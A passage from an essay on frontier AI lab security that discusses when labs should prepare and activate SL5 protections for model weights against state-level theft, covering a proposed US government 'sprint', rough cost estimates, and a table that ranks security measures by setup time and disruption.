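The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, or within three to six months according to the group's own page. It doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 today. This splits the lead time into years of preparation and a few months of activation. Once the preparation is complete, a lab needs to foresee danger or OC5 interest only about six months ahead.

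Even if a lab can activate SL5 in six months, it may still have little time to spare. OpenAI released its first model with High capability in cybersecurity about six months before it could no longer rule out Critical capability. A lab that had finished its preparations and began activating SL5 at the High threshold would have been ready just in time. If it had waited for clear evidence of Critical capability, it would have had a dangerous model for about six months before SL5 was in place.

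### A proposed national sprint

Sella Nevo, a lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the American government to pay for much of the preparation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House and involving defence, energy, intelligence and science agencies. Like the task force, he wants labs to be able to reach SL5 quickly without being required to do so at once. He argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI research.

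The programme has five parts:

- **Software:** audit the code that labs depend on, rewrite insecure parts and develop mathematical proofs that critical programs work as intended.
- **Hardware:** make the government's anti-tampering technology available to chip makers and trace where parts come from.
- **People:** develop faster screening for staff with sensitive access and protect them from threats.
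- **Facilities:** build small secure data centres first and full-scale ones later.
- **Operations:** have American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, and warn labs about real threats.

The small data centres would run models but not train them from scratch. They would let engineers test SL5 measures before anyone paid for a full-scale version. Nevo also wants them to serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out to be critical after training. A lab that had misjudged its danger date could move its model to one of them without waiting years for a building, though this would not help if someone had already stolen the weights.

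Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. If they reduced risk by as much as in the earlier example, an extra $20 billion of spending would be justified only if the potential loss were at least about $76 billion ($20 billion / 0.2625). The theft of an ordinary commercial model probably wouldn't do that much harm. This calculation overstates the loss needed to justify the spending, because much of the money would buy chips and power that labs need anyway, and several labs could share the facilities for years. But it suggests that early state interest alone can justify the small facilities more easily than the full-scale ones.

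Nevo doubts that labs will do this on their own, because they bear only part of the harm and compete with one another. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility.

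A government programme might also start too late, because agencies need money, staff and agreement on who is in charge. Nevo therefore designed the parts to be useful separately, so an agency could start one without waiting for the rest. Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot that would run models under advanced security to find out what it costs. The task force is already building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to the research training programme MATS.

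### What to start now and what can wait

A lab can sort security measures by how long they take to set up and how much they disrupt daily work. Quick measures with little disruption are worth having as soon as anyone might attack. Slow measures need an early start, even if the lab won't use them for years. Quick but very disruptive measures can wait until the lab has more reason to expect an OC5 operation or a dangerous model. The estimates of setup time and disruption below are rough.

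| Measure | Time to set up | Disruption to research | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict control of checkpoints, isolated management networks, incident plans | Weeks to months | Low | Now |
| Checks on applicants, an insider-risk team, decoy files | Months | Low to moderate | Now |
| Software that lets staff use weights but not copy them | Months | Moderate | Now |
| Agreements with chip makers on security features | Years | Very low | Now |
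| Sites and designs for shielded buildings | Years | Very low until staff move in | Now |
| A vetting system and any legal powers it needs | Years | Low at first | Now |
| A small secure facility for running models | Probably one to two years | Low if few projects use it | Now, preferably shared |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Years | High | After a pilot, but early enough to be ready for the danger date |
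| A research network with no outside connection | Months, if the buildings exist | Very high | When danger or OC5 interest looks close |
| Two-person rules and a ban on wireless devices in research areas | Weeks to months, if the buildings exist | High | When danger or OC5 interest looks close |

Early state interest most strongly justifies the defences in the first three rows of the table. SweetSpecter and Ding used simple methods, and within months a lab can make such methods much less likely to work. Even someone who thinks a theft before the danger date does little harm should accept these defences, because they also protect the first dangerous model while the slower defences are unfinished.

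For chips and buildings, the lab can start with early steps that cost far less than construction, such as writing security requirements into a chip contract or choosing a site with room for a shielded building. It can stop there and lose little if states turn out to be less interested than it feared. Without these steps, it may miss a whole generation of chips or fill its best site with an ordinary data centre. The lab can wait to decide whether to build until the design is ready, when it should know more about how soon states will take an interest and how soon its models will become dangerous.

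Full SL5 working conditions are the hardest measures to justify by early state interest alone. Under SL5, a lab could not sell access to any model on a network with no outside connection, and researchers could not use video calls in protected areas. A lab that worked this way for years before its models became dangerous could slow down enough to lose its lead. It would do better to rehearse, for example by moving one sensitive project into a small secure facility for a few months and measuring how much the work slows.

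A lab needs to protect its methods on a different schedule from its weights. It can delete old checkpoints or move a model behind stronger defences, but it can't take back an idea that a rival has learned. If states want its methods before they want its models, the lab should now restrict access to the valuable research that outsiders are least likely to rediscover soon, and leave most of its other work open to its staff.
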